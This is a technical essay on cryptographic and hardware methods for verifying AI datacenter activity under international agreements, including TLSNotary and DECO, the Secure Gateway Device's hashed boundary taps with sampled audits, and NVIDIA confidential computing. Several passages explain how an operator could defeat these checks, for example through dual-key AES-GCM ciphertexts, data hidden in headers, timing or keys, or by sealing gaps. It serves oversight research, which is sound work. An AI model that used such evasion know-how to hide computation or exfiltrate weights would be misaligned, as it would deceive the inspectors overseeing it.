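If the customer gives an inspector a saved conversation, the inspector can't tell whether she edited it, even if she includes the ciphertext and session keys. Both ends hold the same session keys, so she could write an answer herself, encrypt it with the server's session key and attach a valid authentication tag. Nobody could distinguish the result from a record the server sent. The server's signature doesn't help, because it covers only the handshake. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a transcript to a screenshot, which anyone can edit.

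Servers could let users prove what a session contained by signing their answers, but few do, and signing would let servers decide what users can prove. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) proposes a protocol that needs no cooperation from the server. A witness has to take part while the session is running, because afterwards the client has had the keys and could have forged the record.

The idea is older than DECO. TLSNotary (2025) traces its project to a post by Dan Smidt on a Bitcoin forum in April 2013, when people who bought bitcoins from strangers could not prove they had paid through their bank. According to Zhang and colleagues, that first design worked only with now-obsolete versions of TLS and did not hide the data from the witness.

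### How DECO splits the session key

In DECO the client and the verifier together play the part of a single TLS client, and the server notices nothing unusual. In the notation of the classic Diffie-Hellman exchange, the handshake works like this:

1. The server sends its certificate and its signed public value B = g^b. The client checks them and forwards them to the verifier, who checks them too.
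2. The verifier picks a secret number v and sends g^v to the client.
3. The client picks a secret number c, multiplies g^c by g^v and sends the product A to the server.
4. The server computes the shared secret A^b as usual. It equals g^(bc) × g^(bv). The client can compute only the first factor and the verifier only the second.

With p = 23 and g = 5, far too small for real use, the numbers could be:

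```
server:    b = 6    B = 5^6 mod 23        = 8
verifier:  v = 3    g^v = 5^3 mod 23      = 10
client:    c = 4    A = 5^4 × 10 mod 23   = 17

shared secret (server)     17^6 mod 23    = 12
client's share              8^4 mod 23    = 2
verifier's share            8^3 mod 23    = 6
both shares together      2 × 6 mod 23    = 12
```

The client and the verifier now have to derive session keys from a secret that neither of them knows. They use secure two-party computation, which lets two parties calculate a result from their secret inputs without revealing them to each other. They write the calculation as a circuit of logic gates, and the work grows with the number of gates. DECO uses elliptic curves, and combining the two shares of the secret directly would take more than 900,000 gates, even excluding the hardest step. Zhang and colleagues reduced this to about 768 gates by converting the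 shares first. Deriving the keys takes another 779,213 gates.

How the client and the verifier split the keys depends on the cipher. Some older TLS ciphers use one key to encrypt and another to make the authentication tag. With these, the client gets the whole encryption key but only a share of the tag key. AES-GCM uses a single key for both, so the client and the verifier each hold a share of it. In either case, the client needs the verifier's help to send a request, but the verifier does not see the request.

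When the answer arrives, the client sends the ciphertext to the verifier as a commitment, which fixes the contents without revealing them. The verifier releases his share of the key only after receiving it. The client can then check that the answer is genuine, but it is too late to forge one.

The prover could give the verifier her encryption key, but that would expose the whole session. DECO also lets her reveal or black out individual passages, or prove a statement about them in zero knowledge. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true, such as that an account holds more than $1,000, without telling him anything else. Such proofs require a lot of computation if they must repeat the decryption of a whole record. For the older ciphers, Zhang and colleagues reduced the work from 1,024 runs of the AES cipher to three.

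A passage that the server really sent can still mislead when it is shown out of context. In an example from the DECO paper, a customer sends his bank's support desk a message containing the text `"balance": $5000`, opens the page that displays his messages, and reveals only that text. DECO prevents this by making the client prove where the passage sits in the structure of the response. The trick would be easier with a chatbot, because a user can ask the model to write a particular sentence. To prove which model had answered, a customer would have to reveal the field in which the service reports the model's name.

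Zhang and colleagues measured DECO with TLS 1.2 over a long-distance connection. The handshake took 2.85 seconds, sending the request took 2.52 seconds, and the proofs for their three applications took 3 to 13 seconds.

### What TLSNotary costs today

TLSNotary now offers two modes. In multi-party computation (MPC) mode, the client and the verifier split the session keys, much as in DECO. In proxy mode, the client runs an ordinary handshake and holds all the keys, while the verifier forwards the client's traffic to the server and records the ciphertext. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compared the modes in May using a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte response. The connection speeds come from TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026), which used the same simulated networks.

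| Connection | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable, 20 megabits per second | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| Mobile 5G, 30 megabits per second | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fibre, 100 megabits per second | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

These times are for a program installed on the user's machine. In a browser, both modes took up to 1.2 seconds longer. TLSNotary has since released its first beta version, which improves performance further.

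MPC mode is slow mainly because the client has to upload about 30 megabytes before the handshake can begin. On the cable connection, this alone takes around 12 seconds. On a faster line, network delay between the client and the verifier matters more, because they exchange messages in about 40 rounds. With a round trip of 200 milliseconds, MPC mode took 13.3 seconds even at 100 megabits per second. Longer responses add little time, about 1.2 seconds for 50 kilobytes. If the client is willing to reveal the whole response, she can give the verifier the key for server-to-client traffic instead of a proof, and the response's length then hardly affects the time.

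Datacenter connections are fast, but a million sessions in MPC mode would still require about 30 terabytes of uploads, whereas a key log for them would take about 308 megabytes. Because a datacenter has so many sessions, an inspector could probably witness only a sample.

MPC mode may also fall behind changes in TLS. In May 2026 the roadmap of PSE, the Ethereum group that develops TLSNotary, listed support for TLS 1.3 as paused. IPTF, another Ethereum group, says that running the quantum-resistant algorithm ML-KEM inside the joint computation is an unsolved problem. MPC mode would therefore not work with a server that required ML-KEM.

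In both modes the proof convinces only the verifier who took part. Others can't rule out that the verifier helped the client invent the session. A verifier who acts for others, called a notary, signs a statement about what he witnessed, and everyone who relies on it has to trust him. They can lower the risk by requiring statements from several independent notaries. States that distrust each other could presumably each appoint one.

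TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a mode that, unlike MPC mode, depends on nobody interfering with the connection between the verifier and the server. The client has the session keys, so an accomplice on that connection could forge the server's responses. A datacenter operator could do this because it controls the whole network behind an inspector's tap.

### Key commitment: can one ciphertext have two meanings?

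In proxy mode, the verifier gets the ciphertext first, and the client uses her key only later to prove what it contains. An inspector who records traffic at a tap and asks for keys afterwards is in a similar position. Both need to know that the ciphertext decrypts to a valid plaintext only under the key that produced it. Albertini, Duong and colleagues call this property key commitment in *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment*. Common ciphers generally do not guarantee it, because their designers aimed to keep outsiders from reading or altering messages and assumed that both ends were honest.

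AES-GCM shows what can go wrong. It calculates the tag from the ciphertext and from two values, H and E, that depend on the key. (E also depends on a number that is different for each message.) For a message of two blocks, C1 and C2, with a third block L that records the length, the formula is:

```
tag = C1·H³ + C2·H² + L·H + E
```

The additions and multiplications follow special rules for 128-bit blocks, but ordinary algebra still works. Someone who knows two keys can calculate H and E for each, choose C1 freely, and set the two tags equal. This leaves a linear equation with one unknown, C2, which is easy to solve. The resulting ciphertext has a valid tag under both keys and decrypts to a different text under each.

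Making both texts meaningful takes more work, because the forger can choose each block's text under only one of the keys, and the other key turns that block into gibberish. It is feasible with file formats that let software skip unreadable parts. An operator with machines at both ends of a link could use the first key for its real work and later give the inspector the second, which decrypts the same traffic into a harmless file. A customer could not do this to an honest server's answers, because the server creates the ciphertext.

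Albertini and colleagues describe two remedies. One adds a separate commitment to the key. The other is a simpler change to ciphers such as AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, but it needs its own security analysis for each cipher. Usually the sender puts a fixed block, such as all zeros, before the message, and the receiver rejects any decryption that does not start with it. Bellare and Hoang modified AES-GCM so that the ciphertext commits to the key without becoming longer. They also developed HtE, a method that extends the commitment to all the other inputs of the encryption. *Universal Context Commitment without Ciphertext Expansion*, by Bhattacharjee, Bhaumik and Dhar, discusses HtE and a similar method called CTX. All these remedies change how the sender encrypts, so they cannot add a key commitment to ordinary TLS traffic that has already been recorded.

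In ordinary TLS 1.3, the handshake can tie a recorded session to one set of keys, even if the cipher does not. The recorded key shares A and B determine a single shared secret, and the key schedule derives every traffic secret from it and the handshake messages. An operator that has to show this derivation therefore cannot substitute a second key. The operator could let the inspector repeat the derivation from the private number b, but only if it had kept b along with its key log. Sessions resumed from a ticket without fresh key shares are harder to check because their keys come from an earlier connection.

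The operator can also prove in zero knowledge how its keys were derived. TLSNotary's proxy mode does this for TLS 1.2. The client proves that its keys come from a secret that also produces the two checksums at the end of the recorded handshake. The verifier learns neither the secret nor the keys.

### Zero-knowledge middleboxes

Grubbs, Arun and colleagues designed such proofs for TLS 1.3 in *Zero-Knowledge Middleboxes* (2022) to settle a dispute about network filters. Schools and companies often block websites by reading the requests computers send to look up a site's address. Encrypting these requests makes this impossible, and APNIC's *Unpacking zero-knowledge middleboxes* (2022) reports that many network operators resist encrypted lookups for this reason.

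With a zero-knowledge middlebox, the user's computer sends the encrypted request together with a proof. The proof must show that the key belongs to the recorded handshake, that the ciphertext decrypts to some text under this key, and that the text complies with the network's policy, for example because the site is not on a blocklist. It reveals to the middlebox only that the request complies. The server runs unmodified TLS 1.3 and is not involved in the proof.

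The burden falls mostly on the client, which may have to store hundreds of megabytes. In some applications, the proof also adds tens of seconds of delay. Grubbs and colleagues considered this too slow for interactive browsing, but close enough to be worth improving. Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues later built *Zombie*, which moves most of the work to idle periods between requests. They called the earlier performance impractically poor and described their own as on "the verge of practicality".

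An AI operator could in principle prove to a device at the facility boundary that each outgoing message follows a rule. This would be simplest for rules about form, such as requiring each message to be an answer in a declared format and below a certain length. Writing a rule to detect model weights or the results of a forbidden training run is much harder. The operator could also encrypt or disguise such data before sending them over TLS, and a proof about the TLS layer would then cover only the disguised data.

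### When the operator runs the server

These proofs only show what the two ends sent each other. To draw conclusions about the world, the verifier also has to trust the server. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption in their security model: "We assume an honest server". The assumption is reasonable for a bank, which has little reason to lie on a customer's behalf. But in an inspection, the server belongs to the operator whose declarations the inspector wants to check.

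A server that cooperates with the client undermines DECO and TLSNotary in two ways. First, the server always has the complete session keys. If it gives them to the client, the client can forge records before committing to them, so splitting the client's key achieves nothing. Second, even without forgery, the operator can have its server send whatever it wants the inspector to see. A log that falsely shows no training run would still produce a valid proof. On east-west links the operator owns both ends, so it can do either. A recording from a tap would at least establish that the ciphertext crossed the wire, and a proof tied to the handshake would establish its plaintext, but the plaintext could still be a decoy.

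The protocols work better when an outsider is the client. In MPC mode the connection comes from the customer's own device and looks normal, so an AI service could not tell which sessions involved a notary. A customer who found a service offering a banned capability could prove to an inspector that the service gave the relevant answer, without revealing the rest of her conversation. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes a similar use for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. When an agent calls a remote service, a notary vouches for the exchange without seeing its plaintext. Such a proof identifies the server that sent the answer but not the model that produced it, and it cannot reveal a training run that never contacts customers.

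Another approach is to check the server's software with an enclave. *Verification of Lightning Network Channel Balances with Trusted Execution Environments (TEE)* (2025) puts the enclave's hardware-signed report inside the server's answer. A TLSNotary-type proof then shows that this server sent the answer at a particular time, so auditors can check it later. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) tests TLSLatch, a system meant to add attestation to TLS sessions without changing the service.

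Enclaves can also replace the cryptographic proof, and they are faster. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) describes how the payment service Peer moved its checks into an enclave at Amazon and cut the time from about thirty seconds to less than one. TLSNotary, which openly prefers its own method, objects that the user's login data are now in plaintext inside that enclave for about a second. It recommends putting the verifier in the enclave instead, where it would still see only ciphertext and its owner would find it harder to sign a false statement. In a datacenter inspection, this would protect customers' data from the verifier, but the server could still send false data unless it also ran in an enclave whose code the inspector had checked.

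## Network taps at the datacenter boundary: a proposal for checking AI agreements

TLSNotary and DECO can prove what a single session contained, but only if someone chooses to prove it. An inspector checking an AI agreement also has to find work that the operator does not disclose, and network taps are meant to help with this. The operator, as the prover, declares what its machines have computed, and the verifier checks that these declarations account for all the data that crossed the facility boundary. A secretly trained model is of little use if it can't leave the building and nobody outside can query it, so a complete record of outgoing traffic would limit what an operator could gain by cheating.

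### From bandwidth limits to hashed traffic

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method that requires neither keys nor access to code. Inspectors would divide a datacenter's accelerators into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the gradients that the groups would have to exchange in a large training run.

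Encryption does not affect this method, because the method limits only the amount of data. But it can be used only to check whether the chips are taking part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart also list progress in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, among the main difficulties for verification in general.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, wanted to examine the data as well. They split the verifier's job into four tasks:

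- confirm that declared work happened as described
- confirm that it followed the rules
- rule out undeclared work in known datacenters
- rule out hidden datacenters

Network taps between chips, servers or racks would help check declarations and find undeclared work. The taps would record random samples, because a single tap that recorded everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds or less. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

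In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues proposed installing simple, single-purpose verification hardware in datacenters and building a separate datacenter, checked by both sides, that could analyse secret data without revealing it. They judge that states cannot verify rules on datacenter computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Cankaya and colleagues also credit them with introducing the "digital perimeter", which commits the operator to the traffic of a whole cluster.

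Cankaya and colleagues used these ideas to design the Secure Gateway Device. They moved the tap to the datacenter boundary, which carries so much less traffic than the accelerator fabric that the device can hash all of it. The device does not search for hidden datacenters or decide whether the declared work was allowed.

### One request through the Secure Gateway Device

In the design's standard layout, a user's request takes this path:

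1. The request reaches the site's border router as ciphertext.
2. A gateway inside the building decrypts it and passes on the plaintext.
3. The Secure Gateway Device normalises the packet. It overwrites header fields that the sender could have chosen freely and holds the packet until a scheduled moment.
4. The device hashes the payload, which is the packet's actual content, and sends the hash to the verifier over a separate fibre.
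5. The device forwards the packet to the servers that run the model.

The answer passes back through the same equipment. Its payload is also hashed before the gateway encrypts it and sends it out of the datacenter.

The device normalises packets because a dishonest operator could hide information in details that do not affect the message, such as free header fields or the exact time of sending. A hash of the payload would not reveal the hidden information. The device can set some fields to zero, but it fills others with random numbers because an attacker who could guess them might be able to hijack the connection.

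If the prover or the verifier supplied these random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them. They therefore generate the numbers together. Each side picks a number and commits to it, which means that it can't change the number later. Then both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them bit by bit, writing a 1 wherever they differ:

```
prover's number      1011
verifier's number    0110
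result               1101
```

The result is random as long as at least one side picked its number at random. The two sides prepare long lists of these results in advance, so packets don't have to wait for them. The device also stores the original values it replaced so that it can restore them in the replies, which takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

Holding packets back adds little delay compared with the time a language model takes to generate text. Cankaya and colleagues consider a window of 10 milliseconds, and a model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

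The processor that calculates the hashes belongs to the verifier and handles customers' plaintext, so the prover has to be sure that the processor sends out only hashes. An optical splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. Since the prover has the same plaintext, it can calculate the hashes itself and compare them with that copy.

The prover also controls a small device that sends the hashes on at regular intervals, so that their timing can't carry a message either. The verifier uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't changed the hashes. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya and colleagues see this as the main advantage of the design, because rival states would find it very hard to agree that any particular chip is free of hidden functions.

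The prover has another reason to worry because all its traffic now passes through a device that could alter it. Cankaya suggests putting passive taps before and after the device so that the prover can compare what went in with what came out.

### Could the verifier guess the plaintext from the hashes?

Nobody can reverse a hash, but the verifier could hash likely messages and look for matches. Suppose each hash covers a message containing one token of a streamed answer, and the rest of the message is predictable. A model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens, so the verifier would need to compute only about 200,000 hashes to build a table of every possibility.

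Longer passages are harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how long a passage has to be, assuming that the verifier has one chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin:

```
hashes the chip can calculate in a month             5.2 × 10^20
tokens it can guess if all 200,000 are possible      log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(200,000) = 3.9
tokens it can guess if only 1,000 are plausible      log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(1,000)   = 6.9
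```

The last line is more realistic, because only a small part of the vocabulary is likely to follow any given word. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time. Alternatively, the device can compute each hash over many packets. When a hash covers 100 Ethernet frames, guessing is hopeless even if each frame contains a single token. The streamed messages may also include timestamps, which the verifier would have to guess too.

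### How an audit works

The verifier now has a long list of hashes. To audit the prover, it picks some at random and asks the prover to account for them. The prover can do this only if it has kept a careful index.

Suppose each hash covers 150 frames, with one token in each frame. One prompt produces an answer of 120 tokens, and the next produces an answer of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens belong to the next hash. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover has to supply both prompts, both answers and the position where the second answer was cut.

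The prover sends these data to a verification facility, which rebuilds the 150 frames and hashes them. If the result matches, the prover has supplied the data that crossed the tap. The facility can then run the declared model on the prompts to see whether it gives the same answers. Without this step, the prover could use an undeclared model and still pass the hash check by keeping perfect records of its output.

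Baker and colleagues describe how such a facility could protect both sides. The verifier would provide, secure and operate the computers, so it could rely on their results. The prover would supervise their use and control everything that leaves the building, including any storage devices staff carry. The verifier would learn whether the records matched but would not see the prompts or the model's weights.

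If enough of the audited records match, the verifier can also estimate how much computing the declared work required. A datacenter that was fully occupied with declared work had no capacity left for a secret training run. The boundary tap alone can't rule out such a run, because training may send almost nothing outside the datacenter while it is going on. Cankaya and colleagues recognise that their device makes it harder for an operator to get the results out but does not directly prevent the secret work.

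Running the model again may not reproduce an answer exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, which is sometimes enough to change the next token. Baker and colleagues recommend remedies such as recording the random seeds, rerunning the whole batch of requests that the accelerator processed together, and using integer arithmetic. Cankaya and colleagues cite more recent work that obtained identical results with the same hardware, software and batch size. An auditor who tolerates small differences also leaves the operator some room to hide data in the answers, which Cankaya and colleagues regard as the largest remaining gap in their design.

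### Keeping the records

The prover has to store everything that the device has hashed for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya and colleagues calculate an upper limit for a site with 100,000 accelerators that all serve users at full speed:

```
100,000 accelerators × 2,000 tokens per second    = 200 million tokens per second
200 million tokens × 200 bytes                    = 40 gigabytes per second
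40 gigabytes per second for one year              = about 1,260 petabytes
```

A token needs only a few bytes, but a streaming service may wrap each one in about 200 bytes of packaging. Storing a year's records on 28-terabyte hard drives at €500 each would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a datacenter. The prover could shrink the records greatly by compressing them, or by storing only the tokens and rebuilding the packaging when needed.

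Customers may object to storing the data more strongly than accountants object to the cost. Some AI companies promise business customers not to keep their data, and a long archive of prompts would be an attractive target for thieves. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could keep the data for only a few days, or large customers could store their own records and submit them on request.

Another of their suggestions suits the Secure Gateway Device particularly well. The verifier picks a random sample of the hashes without knowing what data they represent. The prover keeps the data for that sample and could delete almost everything else soon afterwards. However, if the verifier became suspicious of a particular week months later, little data would be left to examine.

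### Where to put the tap

The position of the tap determines what the prover has to store.

| Arrangement | What the tap records | What the prover has to keep | Who can decrypt or read the data in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary tap behind TLS termination | Hashes of plaintext | The plaintext | The verification facility |
| Boundary tap before TLS termination, or a site with encrypted internal links | Hashes of ciphertext | The plaintext and the session keys | The verification facility, after it receives the keys |
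| Taps between chips, servers or racks, with restricted disclosure of keys | Samples of the traffic, which may be ciphertext | The keys | Only chips that the prover oversees |

The simplest place for a tap is behind TLS termination, because the audit then needs no keys. The verifier does not have to trust the gateway either, because anything the gateway receives from the accelerators has already passed the tap and been hashed. But not every network has a point where all the traffic is plaintext. Google decrypts data in each receiving machine, so a tap just behind its front-end servers would still copy ciphertext. An operator with such a network would have to route its traffic through a new gateway or store its session keys.

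With a tap on ciphertext, the prover stores the session keys next to the plaintext. It may not need to store the ciphertext too, because TLS 1.3 always produces the same ciphertext from the same record, key and record counter. The prover can rebuild the ciphertext if it has noted how the software divided and padded the data. The facility then checks the rebuilt ciphertext against the hash. It should also check that the key belongs to the recorded handshake, because common ciphers lack key commitment. This arrangement fails if only an enclave has the keys, because the prover can't supply them.

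Baker and colleagues are more concerned with who receives the keys. Their taps would be inside the datacenter, where the traffic between accelerators may be encrypted, and they warn that sharing keys could weaken security. They would therefore disclose the keys only to chips that the prover oversees. The verifier could have these chips decrypt and analyse the samples, but could not obtain a key and use it to decrypt traffic its intelligence service had recorded elsewhere.

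This restriction would be just as useful for a tap at the boundary. If the hardware doesn't allow keys to be disclosed this way, Baker and colleagues suggest leaving the encryption off in normal operation.

### When to release keys, and who chooses them

Cankaya and colleagues propose that the prover release session keys only after the sessions end, so that nobody can use them to tamper with live traffic.

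The delay is a problem for internal connections, which may stay open for days. Refreshing the key within a connection doesn't help, because anyone with the earlier secret can derive the later ones. The operator would have to close the connections regularly and perform new handshakes with fresh key shares. An audit could then lag behind the traffic by no more than, say, a day.

A key is a long random number, so a prover that picks its keys freely could hide information in them, as it could in header fields. A fixed rule for generating keys would prevent this, but an attacker who learned the rule could predict the keys. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating keys jointly, in the same way as the random numbers for the headers.

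That method would need a change before being used for keys. When both sides reveal their numbers, the verifier's equipment can also calculate the result, and if the result were a key, the equipment could read live traffic. One solution would be for the prover to commit to its number and keep it secret until the audit, while the verifier reveals its own number immediately. Only the prover could then calculate the key. At the audit, the prover would reveal its number, and the facility could check that the prover had followed the procedure.

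Joint generation is also easier on internal links, where the operator controls both ends and can set the keys as the agreement requires. On a user's TLS connection, the session keys depend partly on a random number from the user's device, so the prover and the verifier can at most agree on the server's contribution.

### A key opens one layer

A session key decrypts only its own layer of encryption. Suppose a tap on the fibre outside the building copies a packet encrypted with MACsec on the outside, then IPsec, then TLS. The prover would need the keys to all three layers, so the switch, gateway and server where these layers end would each have to log their keys. If the switch had discarded its keys, the other two logs would be useless for this recording. Moving the tap inward past the switch and the gateway would leave only TLS to decrypt.

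A file that the prover encrypted before sending it over TLS would still be ciphertext once the TLS encryption was removed. The verifier can't tell from the bytes whether they are a customer's encrypted backup or a stolen copy of a model. This is manageable for a chatbot, because the facility can rerun the model and check that the output matches, a test that random-looking bytes would fail. For a cloud company that rents machines to thousands of customers, the verifier would need rules on how much unexplained ciphertext may leave the site, or would have to ask the customers for their keys.

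### How large is a day's key log?

Cankaya assumes that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators handles 10,000 requests per second. If every request opens its own TLS session, and the operator logs one secret for each direction in the SSLKEYLOGFILE format, which takes 308 bytes per session, the log grows like this:

```
10,000 sessions × 86,400 seconds       = 864 million sessions per day
864 million × 308 bytes                = about 266 gigabytes per day
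266 gigabytes × 365                    = about 97 terabytes per year
```

Four of the drives mentioned above would hold a year's keys, for about €2,000. The plaintext records of the same site could reach almost 3,500 terabytes per day, about 13,000 times the volume of the keys. In practice, many requests share a connection, which would make the key log smaller. But a request may also cross several encrypted links inside the datacenter. Five such links, each with a new session, would add about 1.3 terabytes of keys per day.

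Storing the log is therefore a minor obstacle. Protecting it from theft is harder, because its 266 gigabytes fit on a portable drive. The operator could reduce the risk by deleting the keys of sessions that the verifier didn't pick, as with the plaintext.

### How many records does the verifier have to check?

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

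```
chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

The term (1 − p) is the chance that a single check finds nothing wrong, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k checks find nothing wrong. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records, with 3,200 checks:

```
1 − 0.999^3,200 = 1 − 0.041 = 0.959, or about 96%
```

The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so the verifier needs the same number of checks for a million records as for a billion if the same fraction is false. If each record is one of the 864 million sessions above, 3,200 checks would expose only one session in 270,000 to the verification facility.

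The result depends heavily on how much the prover cheats:

| Share of false records | Chance of detection with 3,200 checks | Checks needed for about 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost 100% | 320 |
| 0.1% | 96% | 3,200 |
| 0.01% | 27% | 32,000 |
| 0.001% | 3% | 320,000 |

Sampling works well against an operator that secretly serves a forbidden model to many customers, but badly against one that only needs to send out a single short result. The verifier can improve its chances by continuing to sample, since an operator that cheats every day has to avoid detection in every audit.

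The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If the facility detected only half of them, for example because it tolerated too much variation in the answers, 3,200 checks would have about an 80% chance of finding the 0.1%. The prover must not know in advance which records the verifier will pick. In this design, the prover has to commit to all the records first, because the verifier already has their hashes.

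### Cost and state of development

Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 accelerators produces about 600 gigabits per second of traffic with the outside world when it serves users at full capacity. Because the real figure could be higher, the cost estimate allows for 100 times as much. At that size, the taps would need about 150 field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, and about 300 optical transceivers, which convert light into electrical signals and back:

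```
150 FPGAs × $5,000            = $750,000
300 transceivers × $450       = $135,000
total                         = $885,000
```

xAI's Colossus 1, a datacenter of this size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the parts would add roughly 0.01%. Cankaya puts the cost of optical taps inside the datacenter at about 0.2 to 1.5%. The estimate for the boundary leaves out the guards, cameras and inspections that would stop an operator from running a cable around the tap, and these could easily cost more than the electronics. The estimate also rests on a guess about traffic, because Cankaya had no data on what large AI datacenters send and receive.

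Most of the parts needed for the Secure Gateway Device already exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and the traders on that network also have reasons to hide what they do. Other researchers have built equipment that normalises headers on 100-gigabit links. But those systems are designed for one party that owns and trusts the equipment, whereas the Secure Gateway Device has to satisfy two parties that distrust each other.

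Nobody has yet shown that the parts work together in this way. Cankaya and colleagues report only a Python simulation, which processed about 39 megabits per second. A single 100-gigabit link is about 2,500 times faster. They expect a small team could build a demonstration within a few months, using one device, one server to run a model and another server for the audits.

A demonstration like that could settle whether the hashes can be reproduced reliably and whether users notice the delay. It would provide less evidence about security, which depends on how well the device withstands experts trying to defeat it. It also wouldn't test reliability at full scale. If the device failed, the accelerators behind it would be cut off from their users, and Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 accelerators may earn $100,000 per day.

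### The site has to be sealed

The system assumes that data can leave only through the tap. An undeclared fibre, a radio link or an employee with a hard drive would defeat it, and the hashes would still match. Cankaya and colleagues leave sealing the site to others.

Cankaya looked into known ways of getting data out of an isolated computer without a cable and considered them a negligible risk at a site with basic defences, mainly because they are so slow. More ordinary routes seem harder to close because a large datacenter has hundreds of staff and contractors, constant deliveries of equipment, and broken drives that need disposal. The operator also controls the building, so inspectors would have to guard against the people who normally provide its security.

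The assumption is easier to meet if the agreement is about large amounts of data. A terabyte of model weights or millions of answers to customers would be hard to smuggle out over a slow channel. But even a very slow leak would be enough for a short, valuable result, such as the design of a weapon.

### The conflict with SL5

The draft SL5 standard for protecting model weights would make tapped traffic harder to check, because it calls for at least two encryption devices in series on links between facilities. A tap on the fibre outside these devices would capture ciphertext under two layers of encryption. To decrypt a sample, the prover would need session keys from both devices, but certified encryption hardware is normally designed not to export its keys in readable form.

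The tap could instead go on the inner side, before the traffic reaches the encryption devices, where it could hash data without the two outer layers of encryption. But this would place a processor supplied by the verifier in one of the most sensitive parts of the site, with a fibre leading out of the building. In an agreement between the United States and China, the verifier would be one of the states that the SL5 draft is supposed to keep out. The optical splitter would let the prover see everything the processor sends, but the prover's security staff might still refuse to allow the processor there.

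They might accept it more readily without the outgoing fibre. Cankaya also considers delivering the hashes in batches on a storage medium, collected while both sides watch. This would suit an SL5 site, where larger transfers already have to travel on encrypted physical media. As with the fibre, the verifier would have to insist that the device hashes whatever the operator writes to those media, since a disk carried through the door could otherwise contain the whole model.

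The tap could also stay outside if the verification facility had its own pair of matching encryption devices. The boundary devices would encrypt the keys of the selected sessions and send them to this pair, which would decrypt the samples without revealing the keys. Manufacturers would have to build this function, and the boundary devices would have to keep old session keys that they would normally erase. An attacker who broke into the devices could then read past traffic, which presumably conflicts with the aims of the SL5 draft.

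The least intrusive option is to limit the amount of data, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. An SL5 site already has to restrict how fast data can leave the areas where it handles model weights. The verifier could measure the volume of ciphertext on the outer fibre without holding any keys or placing equipment inside the site. At one megabit per second, no more than 10.8 gigabytes could leave in a day. But the same link could carry hundreds of thousands of short answers a day from a model the operator had never declared.

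## NVIDIA's confidential computing: keys the datacenter operator does not hold

A verifier who taps encrypted traffic needs the datacenter operator to store the session keys. In 2023, NVIDIA first released confidential computing, a mode for its datacenter graphics processing units (GPUs) in which the operator never has those keys.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is meant for customers who run their software on someone else's machines. A cloud company usually divides a server into virtual machines (VMs) with a program called a hypervisor, and whoever controls the hypervisor can read each VM's memory. Some newer processors prevent this with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which isolate and encrypt a VM's memory. A VM protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM), and it is a type of trusted execution environment (TEE) that contains a whole VM. But this protects data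 only in the CPU and its memory, and AI models run mostly on GPUs. NVIDIA's mode extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts data moving between the GPU and the CPU.

### How the CVM and the GPU agree on keys

Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the set-up, which works roughly like this:

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it.
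2. As the GPU boots, a fixed part of the chip checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset. The GPU also records hashes of its firmware and settings, which engineers call measured boot.
3. The hypervisor starts the CVM and assigns the GPU to it.
4. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the CVM, opens a session with the GPU's firmware using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating hardware. The two sides perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange and derive session keys.
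5. The customer's software asks the GPU for an attestation report. The signature on this report traces back to a private key that NVIDIA fuses into each chip during manufacture and that no software or firmware can read.
6. A verification service compares the GPU's report, and a similar one from the CPU, with a list of known-good values.
7. If they match, the customer releases its secrets to the CVM, such as the key to an encrypted model, and the GPU starts work.
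8. At the end, the system clears the GPU, and both sides destroy their keys.

The hypervisor relays the SPDM messages but sees only the public halves of the Diffie-Hellman exchange. It can't substitute its own because the GPU signs the exchange with its device key, which is fused into the chip. As in TLS 1.3, the Diffie-Hellman exchange gives the session forward secrecy, so someone who later extracts the device key still can't decrypt recorded traffic.

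NVIDIA runs one such verification service itself. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* notes that attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual requests.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that programs can run on the GPU only after successful attestation. But according to the driver's release notes, which NVIDIA (2025) published in the same month, users can also set the "ready" flag by hand. A customer who skipped attestation might not notice that the operator had started the GPU in developer mode. Encryption still works in that mode, but the GPU's performance counters are accessible and can reveal what a program is doing.

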